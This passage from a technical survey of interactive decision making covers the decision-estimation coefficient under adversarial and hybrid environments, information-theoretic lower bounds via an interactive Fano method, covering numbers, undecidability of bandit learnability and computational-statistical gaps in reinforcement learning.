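If every average of allowed reward functions is also allowed, a bandit class contains its mixtures, so co(ℳ) = ℳ. This condition holds for bandits with A arms, linear bandits and bandits with convex reward functions. Their coefficients are at most A/γ, d/(4γ) and order d⁴/γ respectively, where d is the number of dimensions and the last bound omits logarithmic factors. An adversary adds little difficulty to these problems, and earlier researchers had found low-regret algorithms for all three.

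Extra assumptions can make a bandit class non-convex. Suppose the success probabilities of two arms are either 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 0.6. In a fixed environment, having A = 2 arms and a gap of Δ = 0.1 keeps regret at order A/Δ = 20, up to logarithms. An adversary can use the first model in 55% of rounds and the second in 45%, which shrinks the average gap to 0.01. By choosing the weights based on the number of rounds T, it can force regret of order √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

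For finite-state MDPs, by contrast, the coefficient of co(ℳ) can be exponentially larger than that of ℳ, as the lock-like mixtures in the previous section show.

The earlier test for learnability also applies here. If Π is finite and at least one model gives every policy the same average reward, Foster and colleagues prove that the class is learnable against an adversary exactly when dec_γ(co(ℳ)) falls faster than some positive power of 1/γ. This theorem requires no localisation or tail condition. Π may grow with T, provided that log|Π| is at most of order T^q for some q < 1. For example, if the coefficient falls like 1/γ and log|Π| grows like √T, the regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

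By this standard, MDPs of a fixed finite size are learnable even against an adversary. An agent can treat each policy as a bandit arm, so the coefficient is at most (|Π| − 1)/(4γ). The theorem concerns only the exponent of T, and the exponentially large |Π| appears in the factor multiplying that power of T.

### The information ratio

In 2014, Russo and Van Roy introduced a related measure, the information ratio, for learners that start with a probability distribution over environments. It is the squared regret of a decision divided by the information the decision yields about the best policy. If the ratio is small, the learner can have high regret only in rounds where it learns a lot about the best policy.

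Lattimore and György extended this idea to adversaries in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020), proving that a bound on the ratio also bounds the adversarial regret of mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights. Lattimore's *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) uses a version of the ratio to prove both upper and lower bounds for problems where the learner may not see its own reward. According to Foster and colleagues, the lower bound in that paper always has the right dependence on T but loses factors polynomial in the number of policies. Their own lower bound avoids this loss but requires observed rewards.

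To compare the ratio with the DEC, Foster and colleagues subtract the information instead of dividing by it:

inf_γ(ℳ) = max over μ, min over p, of the average of [ fᴹ(π⋆) − fᴹ(π) − γ·D²(belief about π⋆ after the outcome, belief before) ],

where μ is a joint distribution over models M and rival policies π⋆. They prove that

inf_γ(ℳ) ≤ dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≤ inf_{γ/4}(ℳ).

The DEC measures how well outcomes distinguish models, while this quantity measures how much outcomes change beliefs about the rival policy, and Bayes' rule connects the two. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* points out a practical limit of the equivalence. Known bounds on the information ratio for partial monitoring use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the paper reports none for the squared Hellinger distance.

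The information ratio has the same value for ℳ and for co(ℳ), so it can't show whether a problem is easier when the environment stays fixed. The values are equal because μ may pair a model with a rival that isn't the best policy for that model. In the example with two arms, μ might pair the mixture that uses the first model 55% of the time with arm 1 as the rival. Drawing the first model with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45, with arm 1 as the rival in both cases, gives the same rewards and observations. In the same way, we can replace any distribution over mixtures with one over ordinary models.

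Mixing models can make each observation much less informative. Suppose arm 1 and arm 2 are equally likely to be the rival. If the rival is always the better arm of a fixed model, one success on arm 1 raises the learner's belief in arm 1 from 0.5 to 0.545. If the environment is a 55–45 mixture in favour of the rival, the same success raises it only to 0.5045. The information ratio has to account for mixtures, so it is exponentially large for finite-state MDPs even though fixed MDPs are easy to learn. The DEC, by contrast, can be computed for either ℳ or co(ℳ).

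### Fixed dynamics with changing rewards

In many problems the dynamics stay fixed while the task changes. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) divides the possible models into groups. The adversary commits to one group at the start and may switch freely between models within it. The relevant class then contains only mixtures of models from the same group.

If each group contains all MDPs with the same transition probabilities, mixing within a group only averages the rewards. If the set ℛ of reward functions is convex, the result is again an MDP in ℳ. With 𝒫 for the set of possible transition models, the regret is at most

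T · dec_γ(ℳ) + γ · log(|Π|·|𝒫|),

where the DEC uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fixed environment, the logarithm would be log(|ℛ|·|𝒫|). An adversary that controls only the rewards therefore changes the estimation term but not the DEC.

This is consistent with the lower bound of (SA)^(c√n)/ε² for mixtures that differ only in their rewards, because the two results compare the learner with different policies. Suppose a lamp's wiring is known and fixed, but a fair coin decides before each episode whether the agent earns 1 per press when the lamp is on or when it is off. A policy that remembers the first reward can infer the task and earn 2.5 on average over three presses. Policies that look only at the lamp earn 1.5 on average, as they would if every press gave a reward of ½. Liu and colleagues compare the learner only with policies that depend on the current state, and the expected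 reward of these policies depends only on the average reward function.

If the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode, competing with many policies adds even less to the regret bound, because a term that depends on log A and the horizon replaces log|Π|. With a million states and two actions, log|Π| can be about 693,000, while log A is 0.69. For low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities depend on a small number of hidden features, the method improves the best known regret from order T^(2/3) to order √T when the rewards are linear. Dig-DEC extends this work to value-based learning when the learner sees only the rewards it collects.

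Grouping can help even if the environment stays the same between episodes. A learner can group models by their optimal value function and estimate only the group. This makes estimation easier but gives the opponent more mixtures to choose from. For MDPs in which Q⋆ and the optimal state values are both linear in d known features, Liu and colleagues bound the resulting coefficient by 4dH²/γ. They use this bound to obtain the √T regret mentioned earlier for this problem.

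### Adversaries under other constraints

In *Decision Making in Changing Environments*, Chen and Rakhlin (2025) independently developed a similar framework. The learner knows a collection of constraint sets, each a set of models. The adversary secretly picks one set at the start and then chooses any model from it in each round. The environment is fixed if every set contains exactly one model, while the adversary can choose any model in ℳ in each round if ℳ is the only set.

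| What can change between episodes | Models available to the opponent in the game | Estimation term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ℳ | log of the number of models |
| Rewards only | fixed transitions with any average of allowed rewards | log of the number of policies times transition models |
| Anything within an unknown constraint set | mixtures within each set | log of the number of policies times constraint sets |
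| Everything | co(ℳ) | log of the number of policies |

Chen and Rakhlin use the constrained DEC to prove upper and lower regret bounds of this form, under conditions on the observations and on how fast the coefficient falls. The upper bounds hold for adversaries that react to the learner, and the lower bounds hold even if the adversary only draws every model from a fixed distribution.

One application is corrupted data, where the learner sees the true outcome with probability 1 − β and otherwise sees an outcome chosen by the adversary. Suppose the learner must distinguish a coin with success probability 0.5 from one with success probability 0.6. If β = 1/11, the adversary can report only successes when it corrupts the first coin and only failures when it corrupts the second. Both coins then appear to succeed 54.5% of the time, so the learner cannot tell them apart, however many flips it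 sees. The corresponding coefficient replaces the Hellinger distance with the smallest distance the adversary can achieve through corruption, which is zero in this example.

The framework also covers limits on what the learner may observe, such as privacy rules that add noise to each observation before the learner sees it. If α measures how much an observation may reveal, T private rounds give about as much information as α²T ordinary ones when α is small. With α = 0.1, the learner needs roughly a hundred times as much data. Chen and Rakhlin use this theory to settle an open problem by proving that a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in private linear contextual bandits.

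### Models that specify only part of the environment

The results above still require every model the adversary uses to belong to a known class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this assumption by letting a model leave some things unspecified. One of its examples is a robot whose own movements follow fixed probabilities while the people around it behave unpredictably. A model assigns to each decision a convex set of possible outcome distributions. In every round, the environment may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on the past.

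The value of a decision is its average reward under the worst distribution in its set. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with bets. If the probability of red is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, a bet that pays 100 on red is worth 30, and a bet that pays 100 on any other colour is worth 40. With a single known probability, the two values would add up to 100.

Regret is T times the highest worst-case value of any policy under the true model, minus what the learner earns. This benchmark avoids the exponential lower bound. Suppose a set-valued model specifies only that each episode uses one of the seven lock-like MDPs, and that just one of them offers a reward of 1. The best fixed policy in hindsight may earn 1/7 per episode, but the environment could also never choose the MDP with the reward. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of 0, and the learner can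 have low regret without finding the secret sequence. The regret guarantee is useful only if some policy has a worst-case value above 0 under the true model. If several models are true, regret is defined using the one that gives the highest such value.

Appel and Kosoy adapt the DEC to this setting. The distance from the reference to a model is zero if the reference's outcome distribution lies in the model's set. They show that a class is learnable if the DEC falls at least as fast as some power of the allowed distance and estimation is not too hard. The class is not learnable if the DEC falls more slowly than every power of the distance. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For instance, if the DEC falls like the square root of the distance, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound √T, ignoring estimation.

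Estimation has a new difficulty, because a prediction can agree with the true model and still be too optimistic. If the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the environment always gives 0.8, a constant prediction of 0.9 is too high but never violates the model. Appel and Kosoy's estimation method imitates a prediction market. Each model is a bettor that gains wealth when the market's predictions violate that model, and another bettor gains wealth when the predictions are too optimistic. The method chooses predictions that keep the total wealth constant, which limits both kinds of error.

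For finite-state MDPs with set-valued transitions, the new regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. An earlier algorithm had regret of order H²(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

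Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a bandit version, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and each model is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner must discover these equations, but it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of this problem are NP-hard.

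## Lower-bound proofs that count the cost of estimation

The DEC determines how many rounds a learner needs only up to a factor of log|ℳ|. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, express this through T_DEC(ε), the number of rounds that the constrained DEC implies for an average regret of ε. The constrained DEC at radius r is the largest regret the opponent can cause with a model whose average squared Hellinger distance from the reference is at most r². T_DEC(ε) is 1/r² for the largest r that keeps this regret at or below ε. Up to constants and logarithms,

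T_DEC(ε) ≤ rounds needed ≤ T_DEC(ε) · log|ℳ|.

For an infinite class, the estimation complexity takes the place of log|ℳ|.

Which of the two bounds is loose depends on the class. For a bandit with A unrelated arms, the estimation factor makes the upper bound too large. For a d-dimensional linear bandit, the factor is necessary, because T_DEC is only of order d/ε² but a learner needs about d²/ε² rounds. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 1,000,000. A better theory therefore can't include the estimation complexity in every lower bound or drop it from every upper bound.

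### Two costs in a linear bandit

Suppose rewards have normal noise with variance 1, and the coordinates of the unknown vector θ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance s²/d. The best decision earns a mean reward equal to the length of θ, which is usually close to s. Let d = 100 and s = 0.2.

The mean reward of any decision π of length 1 is ⟨θ, π⟩. Before the learner has any data, this mean has variance s²/d, and data can only reduce the variance. Observing a normally distributed number with variance v through noise of variance 1 yields at most v/2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The learner therefore gains at most s²/(2d) = 0.0002 nats about θ per round, whatever it plays, and needs at least 5,000 rounds to gain one nat. This lower bound on the number of rounds needed for exploration has the same order, d/s², as T_DEC.

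One nat of information is far from enough to find a good decision, because two random directions in high dimension are almost always nearly perpendicular. A decision made without data has probability at most e^(−d/8) of earning even half of the best mean reward, which is about four in a million when d = 100. To find a good decision reliably, the learner needs on the order of d nats, and this is the cost of estimation. The product of the two costs is of order d²/s².

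### Fano's method

Fano's method turns this kind of count into a proof. In its classical form, there are m candidate distributions, and the learner receives data it cannot influence. The candidates must be separated, meaning that for every decision and every pair of candidates, the two losses add up to at least 2Δ. No decision can then have a loss below Δ under two candidates. If nature draws a candidate uniformly at random, the learner's average loss is at least

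Δ · (1 − (I + log 2)/log m),

where I is the mutual information, the average number of nats the data reveal about the candidate. With 1,024 candidates and two nats of information, the bound is 0.61Δ. A learner that ignores the data picks the right decision at most one time in 1,024, and it needs close to log m ≈ 6.9 nats to be right nearly always.

The logarithm of m is the estimation cost missing from the DEC lower bounds. According to Chen and colleagues, those bounds essentially generalise Le Cam's method, which has no such term because it compares only two candidates or two mixtures.

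Fano's method is harder to apply to interactive problems because the mutual information depends on the algorithm's decisions over all T rounds. The linear bandit above is unusually simple because no decision can yield more than 0.0002 nats. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) studies bandits in which the mean reward is a known function f of ⟨θ, π⟩, and the information gained in a round is limited by the average of f(⟨θ, π⟩)². If f(x) = x³ and θ has length 1, this square is 0.000001 when ⟨θ, π⟩ is 0.1 and about 0.016 when it is 0.5. As the learner finds out more about θ, it can align its decisions better with θ and so learn faster.

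This suggests tracking the information from round to round. But mutual information is an average over runs, so Fano's inequality leaves too large a probability that the learner finds a well-aligned decision early by luck. The same work therefore completes the proof with a different notion of information.

The separation condition also limits the classical method. Suppose there are a thousand models, every pair of models has a good decision in common, and no decision is good in more than two models. Every pair then violates the condition, so the classical method gives no lower bound. Yet a learner without data succeeds at most one time in 500, and the problem is almost as hard as if every decision were good in only one model.

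### The interactive Fano method

Chen and colleagues replace the separation condition with a probability. Their method starts with a prior μ over models and a reference distribution Q over complete records of the T rounds, including the learner's final decision. The key quantity is

ρ = the probability that the final decision's loss is below Δ, when the model comes from μ and the record comes independently from Q.

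A record drawn from Q, called "ghost data", contains no information about the model, so any success is luck. In the example with a thousand models, ρ is at most 0.002.

Real records do depend on the model. Let K be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the distribution of the real record. Reducing each run to one bit, success or failure, cannot increase this divergence. If the real probability of success is s and exceeds ρ, it must therefore satisfy

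s·log(s/ρ) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − ρ)) ≤ K.

For ρ = 0.002 and K = 2, s is at most about 0.43, so the learner fails in at least 57% of runs. The theorem also allows other measures of distance, and different choices of prior, reference and distance give the older methods as special cases.

| Method | Prior | Reference distribution Q | Distance | Chance of success on ghost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
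| Le Cam | two models or two mixtures, equally likely | average of the two record distributions | total variation | at most ½ |
| Fano | m separated models, equally likely | average of the m record distributions | Kullback–Leibler | at most 1/m |
| DEC | one model, chosen in response to the algorithm | the algorithm's record in the reference model M̄ | Hellinger | chance that the algorithm's choice in M̄ is also good in the chosen model |

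Assouad's method, another standard technique, applies Le Cam's argument to many yes-or-no questions, such as the sign of each coordinate of θ, and adds up the losses. The method in the DEC row needs no separation condition. It recovers the lower bounds from the constrained DEC, up to constants, and extends them to goals such as estimating the whole model, where earlier DEC bounds were loose in general.

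In the linear bandit, taking Q to be the average record distribution makes K the mutual information. After 20,000 rounds, K is at most 4 nats, while log(1/ρ) is at least 12.5. Any algorithm therefore has a chance of at least 1 − (4 + 0.69)/12.5, or about 62%, of ending with a decision that earns less than half of the best mean reward. Chen and colleagues use this approach to prove a lower bound of order d/√T on the final shortfall, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes at least order d²/ε² rounds. This bound also implies the known regret lower bound of order d√T.

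Later work reduces each run to a different bit. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) uses a random bit whose probability of being 1 can be any bounded function of the loss. This gives lower bounds on the average loss in the worst fraction α of runs. An algorithm that loses 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the others has an average loss of 1, but its average loss over the worst 1% of runs is 100. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) gives a lower bound on the loss that an algorithm must exceed with a given probability, and the bound depends explicitly on that probability.

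### The fractional covering number

Applied to a whole class, the interactive Fano method leads to a new complexity measure, the fractional covering number:

N(ℳ, Δ) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of 1 / p(decisions whose shortfall in M is at most Δ).

N is the average number of decisions a learner must draw blindly from the best distribution p to find a good one in the worst model. Suppose exactly one of A arms is good, and it could be any of them. The uniform distribution gives each arm probability 1/A, and any other distribution gives some arm less, so N = A.

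To derive a lower bound, run the algorithm in a reference model M̄ and let p be the distribution of its final decision. By the definition of N, in some model M of the class p picks a good decision with probability at most about 1/N. Suppose also that one round in any model of the class differs from one round in M̄ by at most C nats. Then T rounds differ by at most TC nats, and a success probability of ½ in M requires TC to be at least about ½·log N − log 2. The published version is

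T ≥ (log N(ℳ, 2Δ) − 2) / (2C).

For mean rewards between 0 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1, C is ½. With a million arms, the bound is about 12 rounds, but the true number is of order A/Δ², or 100 million for Δ = 0.1. The bound is this loose because the proof counts the full C nats for every round, although only pulls of the good arm reveal anything about which arm is good.

The upper bound is of order N(ℳ, Δ/2)/Δ², up to logarithms. A learner can achieve it by drawing slightly more than N decisions from the best p, so that one is very likely good, and treating them as the arms of an ordinary bandit. The two bounds are exponentially far apart, and no formula that uses only N can narrow the gap much. The upper bound has the right order for A unrelated arms, but for linear bandits N grows exponentially with d while the number of samples needed grows only like d², so the lower bound is much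 closer to the true order.

The gap also appears in reinforcement learning. Every twenty-step combination lock has a different correct sequence, so N is 2²⁰, or about a million. But an agent that sees the states opens the lock after at most twenty failures. The gap arises because the covering number doesn't measure what the agent learns from a failed attempt.

Chen and colleagues prove that, despite this gap, a bandit class with normal noise of variance 1 is learnable in a finite number of rounds if and only if N is finite for every Δ > 0. For example, suppose the arms are the points between 0 and 1, and the mean rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. For Δ = 0.1, at least one of the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a mean reward within 0.1 of the best, so N is at most 5. Now suppose there are infinitely many arms, and any one of them could be the only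 arm with mean reward 1 while the rest have mean 0. Then N is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee finding that arm within a fixed number of rounds.

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* gives the same condition in terms of 1/N, which it calls the generalized maximin volume. Its result allows arbitrary bounded noise.

### Undecidable learnability

Without noise, no such characterisation is possible. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, construct a bandit class whose arms are the real numbers and whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The same holds if the goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, since they prove that a noise-free bandit class is learnable exactly when such regret is achievable.

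Their proof translates another learning problem, EMX, into a bandit. An EMX learner sees independent samples from an unknown distribution and has to find a set, from a given family, with nearly the highest probability. Earlier work had shown that the learnability of one such family is independent of ZFC. In the bandit, some arms correspond to sets in the family, and their rewards reflect the sets' probabilities. The exact rewards of other arms encode samples from the unknown distribution, so pulling one of these arms at random gives the learner a sample. Most of the proof shows that the bandit learner gains no other useful information.

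The construction needs exact rewards because a single real number can encode an unlimited amount of information. In a simpler example, a prize is behind one of a thousand doors, and the reward of an extra arm encodes the door's number, so that 0.417 means door 417. Without noise, one pull of the extra arm identifies the right door. With noise of variance 1, telling 0.417 from 0.418 takes on the order of a million pulls, and searching the doors is faster.

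With infinitely many doors and codes between 0 and ½, two pulls still suffice without noise, but no fixed number of pulls is enough with noise. The covering number is infinite in both cases. The noiseless case does not contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because the theorem requires C to be finite. Noise of variance 1 ensures that C is finite, but without noise C is infinite because the KL divergence between two different exact rewards is infinite.

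The extra arm is also the main idea of a result in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025). For the VC dimension and the eluder dimension, a finite set of points and functions is enough to show that the dimension is at least d. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no dimension with this property can characterise noise-free bandit learning. Given any class of dimension at least d, they add an arm whose reward encodes the best arm. The old points and functions still show that the dimension is at least d, but two pulls are now enough. In the example with doors, the eluder dimension stays at 999 or more. Unlike Hanneke and Yang's proof, this one doesn't depend on questions that ZFC leaves open, and it works for finite classes.

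The number of pulls needed therefore depends on the amount of noise as well as the class. Brukhim and colleagues show that for some classes, the maximin volume governs this number when the noise is above one level, while a single pull is enough when the noise is below another, lower level. Their results don't cover the range between these levels for general classes.

Special structure can make a simple measure possible again. If noise-free rewards are always 0 or 1, the learner can stop as soon as it sees a 1. Until then it has seen only zeros, so the rewards can't carry a code. Hanneke and Yang characterise the number of pulls needed in this case with a combinatorial measure. Another case is classification in which the learner guesses a label and is told only whether it was right. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a dimension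 that determines the number of examples needed nearly exactly. This is possible because each input has only one correct label.

### Averages of reward functions

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) extends the characterisation to an adversary that picks a new reward function in every round. In this setting, a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if the fractional covering number of its convex hull is finite for every Δ > 0. This condition also applies when there are infinitely many arms, where the earlier bound for changing environments is useless because it contains log|Π|.

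Averaging reward functions can turn an easy class into an impossible one. Suppose the arms are the points between 0 and 1, and every reward function gives a reward of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. In a fixed environment, a random arm is optimal with probability ½, so N = 2. But an adversary can choose a secret arm and two reward functions that both equal 1 there and are opposite everywhere else. If a fair coin picks between the two functions in each round, the secret arm has an average reward of 1 and every other arm has an average reward of ½. Any distribution over arms gives some arm probability 0, and the adversary can make that arm the secret one, so N is infinite for the hull when Δ is below ½.

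Hanneke and Wang prove that a finite N is necessary by running a successful algorithm on fair coin flips instead of real rewards. If the real rewards are 0 or 1, the flips match them for T rounds with probability 2⁻ᵀ. If the algorithm finds a good arm within T rounds with probability at least 1/2, the simulation finds one with probability at least 2^(−T−1), without any data. So N is at most 2^(T+1), which is about two million for T = 20. This argument loses an exponential factor, as does the lower bound for fixed environments.

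A learner can succeed by drawing enough arms from a good distribution and running a standard bandit algorithm on them, but an adversary that sees the drawn arms could defeat this method by making other arms better. Against such an adversary, the learner uses a finite collection of distributions over arms such that, for every average reward function, at least one distribution almost always picks a good arm. The learner treats each distribution as an arm.

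### Convex classes and MDPs

In fixed environments, Chen and colleagues combine the covering number with the DEC to narrow the exponential gap. Ignoring logarithms and constants, including C, and assuming that the DEC of the hull falls regularly, they prove that

max{ T_DEC(ℳ), log N(ℳ, 2ε) } ≤ rounds needed ≤ T_DEC(co(ℳ)) · log N(ℳ, ε/2).

The lower bound is the maximum of two quantities. If the class is convex, so that co(ℳ) = ℳ, the upper bound is the product of essentially the same two quantities, so it is at most roughly the square of the lower bound. For a bandit with ten arms and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 1,000 and the upper bound is about 2,300. For a linear bandit with a hundred dimensions and the same ε, they are of order 10,000 and a million. Even the combined lower bound is too small by a factor of d in this case, because it takes the maximum of the two quantities. Proving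 the d²/ε² lower bound still requires tracking the mutual information over all rounds.

The upper bound improves on earlier ones because log N is never larger than log|ℳ| or log|Π| and can be much smaller. For bandits with concave reward functions in d dimensions, the estimation complexity of the class is exponential in d, while log N is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The learner only has to locate a good decision, which takes much less information than describing the whole reward function.

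Classes of MDPs are generally not convex, so this result does not determine their complexity. The lock-like mixtures can make the DEC of the convex hull exponentially large, and the upper bound grows with it. The older bound, T_DEC(ℳ)·log|ℳ|, can then be far smaller, even though its log|ℳ| factor comes from estimating the entire model.

Chen and colleagues point out that an upper bound of T_DEC(ℳ)·log N, without the hull, does not hold in general. Earlier work constructed a class of partially observable MDPs in which the number of episodes needed is not polynomial in T_DEC(ℳ) and log|Π|. A proof of the bound for ordinary MDPs would have to use some property that these environments lack. According to Liu and colleagues, a significant gap remains in reinforcement learning after the covering-number results.

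## Counterexamples to reading the measure as the whole difficulty

The DEC theorems bound the number of episodes an agent needs in the worst environment of a class that contains the true one. A problem with a small DEC can still require an infeasible amount of computation. The true environment can also be easy to learn even when the DEC is large. If the true environment is outside the class, a small DEC doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn it in few episodes.

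### Few episodes but no fast algorithm

An agent needs only polynomially many episodes to learn an MDP in which Q⋆ and the optimal state values are both linear in d known features. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, unless NP = RP, no algorithm can learn such an MDP in time polynomial in d, even when transitions are deterministic and there are two actions. NP = RP would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

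The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle has v yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and at most one assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Each state of the MDP corresponds to an assignment and a step number. In the version with three actions, each action flips one variable in the first clause that the current assignment violates. The solution satisfies this clause, so at least one of the flips brings the assignment closer to the solution. An agent that always picks such a flip solves the puzzle in at most v steps.

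An episode ends when the agent finds the solution or after H steps. The reward is then 1 with probability

(1 − (l + m)/(H + v))ʳ,

where l is the number of steps taken, m is the number of variables that are still wrong, and r is a constant. With 100 variables, r = 3 and a horizon of v³, or a million steps, an agent that takes the shortest route to the solution gets the reward with probability above 0.999. An agent that never finds the solution gets it with probability of at most about one in a trillion. A fast algorithm will almost certainly never see this tiny reward, so it has to solve the puzzle.

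The tiny rewards make the value functions linear. With them, the formula above also gives the optimal value of every state. The formula is a polynomial of degree r in the variables of the solution, so the value functions are linear in at most 2vʳ known features, or two million in the example. To solve a puzzle, we can simulate the MDP for a learner, replacing the tiny rewards with 0. With a polynomial-time learner, we could therefore solve such puzzles in polynomial time.

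The DEC theorems allow unlimited computation between episodes, so a problem can have a DEC of 0 and still require a lot of computation. Suppose the agent knows the whole puzzle. The model class then contains a single MDP, so its DEC is 0 and E2D has no regret. But to play the best policy, E2D has to solve the puzzle, and trying every assignment of 100 variables would take up to about 10³⁰ attempts.

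The minimax problem that E2D solves in each round is at least as hard as planning in a known model. Inverse gap weighting and linear programming keep it feasible for bandits and finite-state MDPs. Zhu's efficient contextual bandit algorithms rely on computational subroutines and on a linear structure among the arms. Without such structure, competing with the single best arm is intractable, so the learner competes with a smoothed benchmark instead.

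Later work strengthened the hardness result. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that learning takes time exponential in the number of features and the horizon if randomised algorithms need exponential time for logic puzzles of this kind. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) assumes that the value function of every policy in a set is linear. Learning a near-optimal policy is still NP-hard when the set consists of certain greedy policies.

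Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak show this with a bandit in which a model specifies only part of the environment. The true model is a hidden group of k out of n points. Each arm is also a group of k points, and its guaranteed reward is the share of its pairs of points that lie inside the hidden group. An agent that knew the hidden group would choose it as its arm.

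The environment may show the agent the same network of links after every round, as long as all members of the hidden group are linked to each other. The reward is then the share of pairs in the chosen group that are linked. To get the full reward, the agent has to find k points that are all linked to each other, which is the NP-complete clique problem. A learner with unlimited computing power can see the network after one round and search all groups, of which there are about 17 trillion for 100 points and groups of ten, so its total regret is at most 1. Kosoy and Pathak prove that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee regret of order T^(1−α), up to polynomial factors, for any fixed α > 0.

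### Environments that are easier than the worst one

Suppose a bandit has A = 2 arms with mean rewards 0.7 and 0.5 and normally distributed noise of variance 1. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the worst-case rate √(AT) is about 1,400. A good algorithm pulls the worse arm about 2·log(T)/Δ² times, where Δ = 0.2 is the gap between the arms. This is about 690 pulls, so the total regret is about 138. Over a hundred million rounds, the worst-case rate rises to about 14,000, but the regret on this bandit rises only to about 184.

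The worst-case rate is accurate for bandits whose gap is around 0.001, which is barely detectable after a million pulls. The DEC lower bound shows only that some model in the class causes high regret. If the learner knows the gap in advance, we can remove models with other gaps from the class, and the DEC then gives the smaller rate A/Δ. But the DEC doesn't explain how an algorithm can benefit from a large gap without knowing the gap in advance.

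To define the best possible regret on a single model, one has to exclude algorithms that are good only by luck, such as always playing arm 1 when arm 1 happens to be the best. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, compare only consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than T on every model in the class. A coefficient from work by Graves and Lai in 1997 gives the best regret such an algorithm can achieve on a model M as T grows. It is

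glc(ℳ, M) = min over η of Σ η(π)·(regret of π in M),

subject to Σ η(π)·KL(M(π), M′(π)) ≥ 1 for every M′ in ℳ in which the best decision of M is not optimal.

Here η is an allocation, which specifies how often to take each decision, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coefficient is the least regret an allocation can incur while gathering enough evidence to rule out every model with a different best decision. For large T, the best achievable regret is about glc·log T. In the two-armed bandit, the learner has to rule out models in which the worse arm is slightly better than the other. One pull of the worse arm gives a divergence of Δ²/2 = 0.02, so η is 50 for that arm, and the coefficient is 50 · 0.2 = 10. Multiplying by log T ≈ 13.8 gives the regret of 138.

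### The Allocation-Estimation Coefficient

The best allocation depends on the true model, so the learner has to discover it. Wagenmaker and Foster give an example in which finding it takes most of the effort. Their bandit has A ordinary arms and N tests, and each test gives reward 0. One test returns the number of the best arm with probability at least 0.9, while the others return random numbers.

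The best allocation uses only the working test, so the coefficient of log T stays below a constant however large A and N are. But the learner doesn't know which test works, and finding it can take on the order of N rounds. The minimax regret doesn't reflect this search time either, since a learner can ignore the tests and achieve regret of order √(AT). A worst-case measure such as the DEC therefore can't explain a search time that grows with N.

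Wagenmaker and Foster measure this cost with the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient (AEC):

aec_ε(ℳ, M̄) = min over λ and ω, max over M, of 1 / (average over π ∼ ω of KL(M̄(π), M(π))).

In the AEC game, the learner picks an allocation λ, normalized to a probability distribution, and a second distribution ω for exploring. The opponent may pick any model M for which λ is not within ε of the best allocation. The value of the game is roughly the number of exploration rounds needed to distinguish such a model from the reference. The opponent can gain from a model with the same best decision as the reference, because the allocation that confirms that decision with the least regret may differ between the two models. In the DEC game, the opponent gains nothing from such a model if the learner plays the shared best decision.

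In the example with tests, suppose there are ten ordinary arms and no test works in the reference model. The output of a working test has a divergence of about 1.85 from that of a broken one. If ω is uniform over a thousand tests, the average divergence is 0.00185, so the value is about 540.

The algorithm AE² plays the apparent best decision whenever the data rule out every model in which that decision is not optimal. Otherwise it explores with a mixture of λ and ω. Either λ is already close to the best allocation for the true model, or ω yields information that improves the estimate. The regret is at most

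(1 + ε)·glc·log T + order of (aec + √(aec·log T)),

up to factors that include the logarithm of the size of the class and the inverse of the smallest gap.

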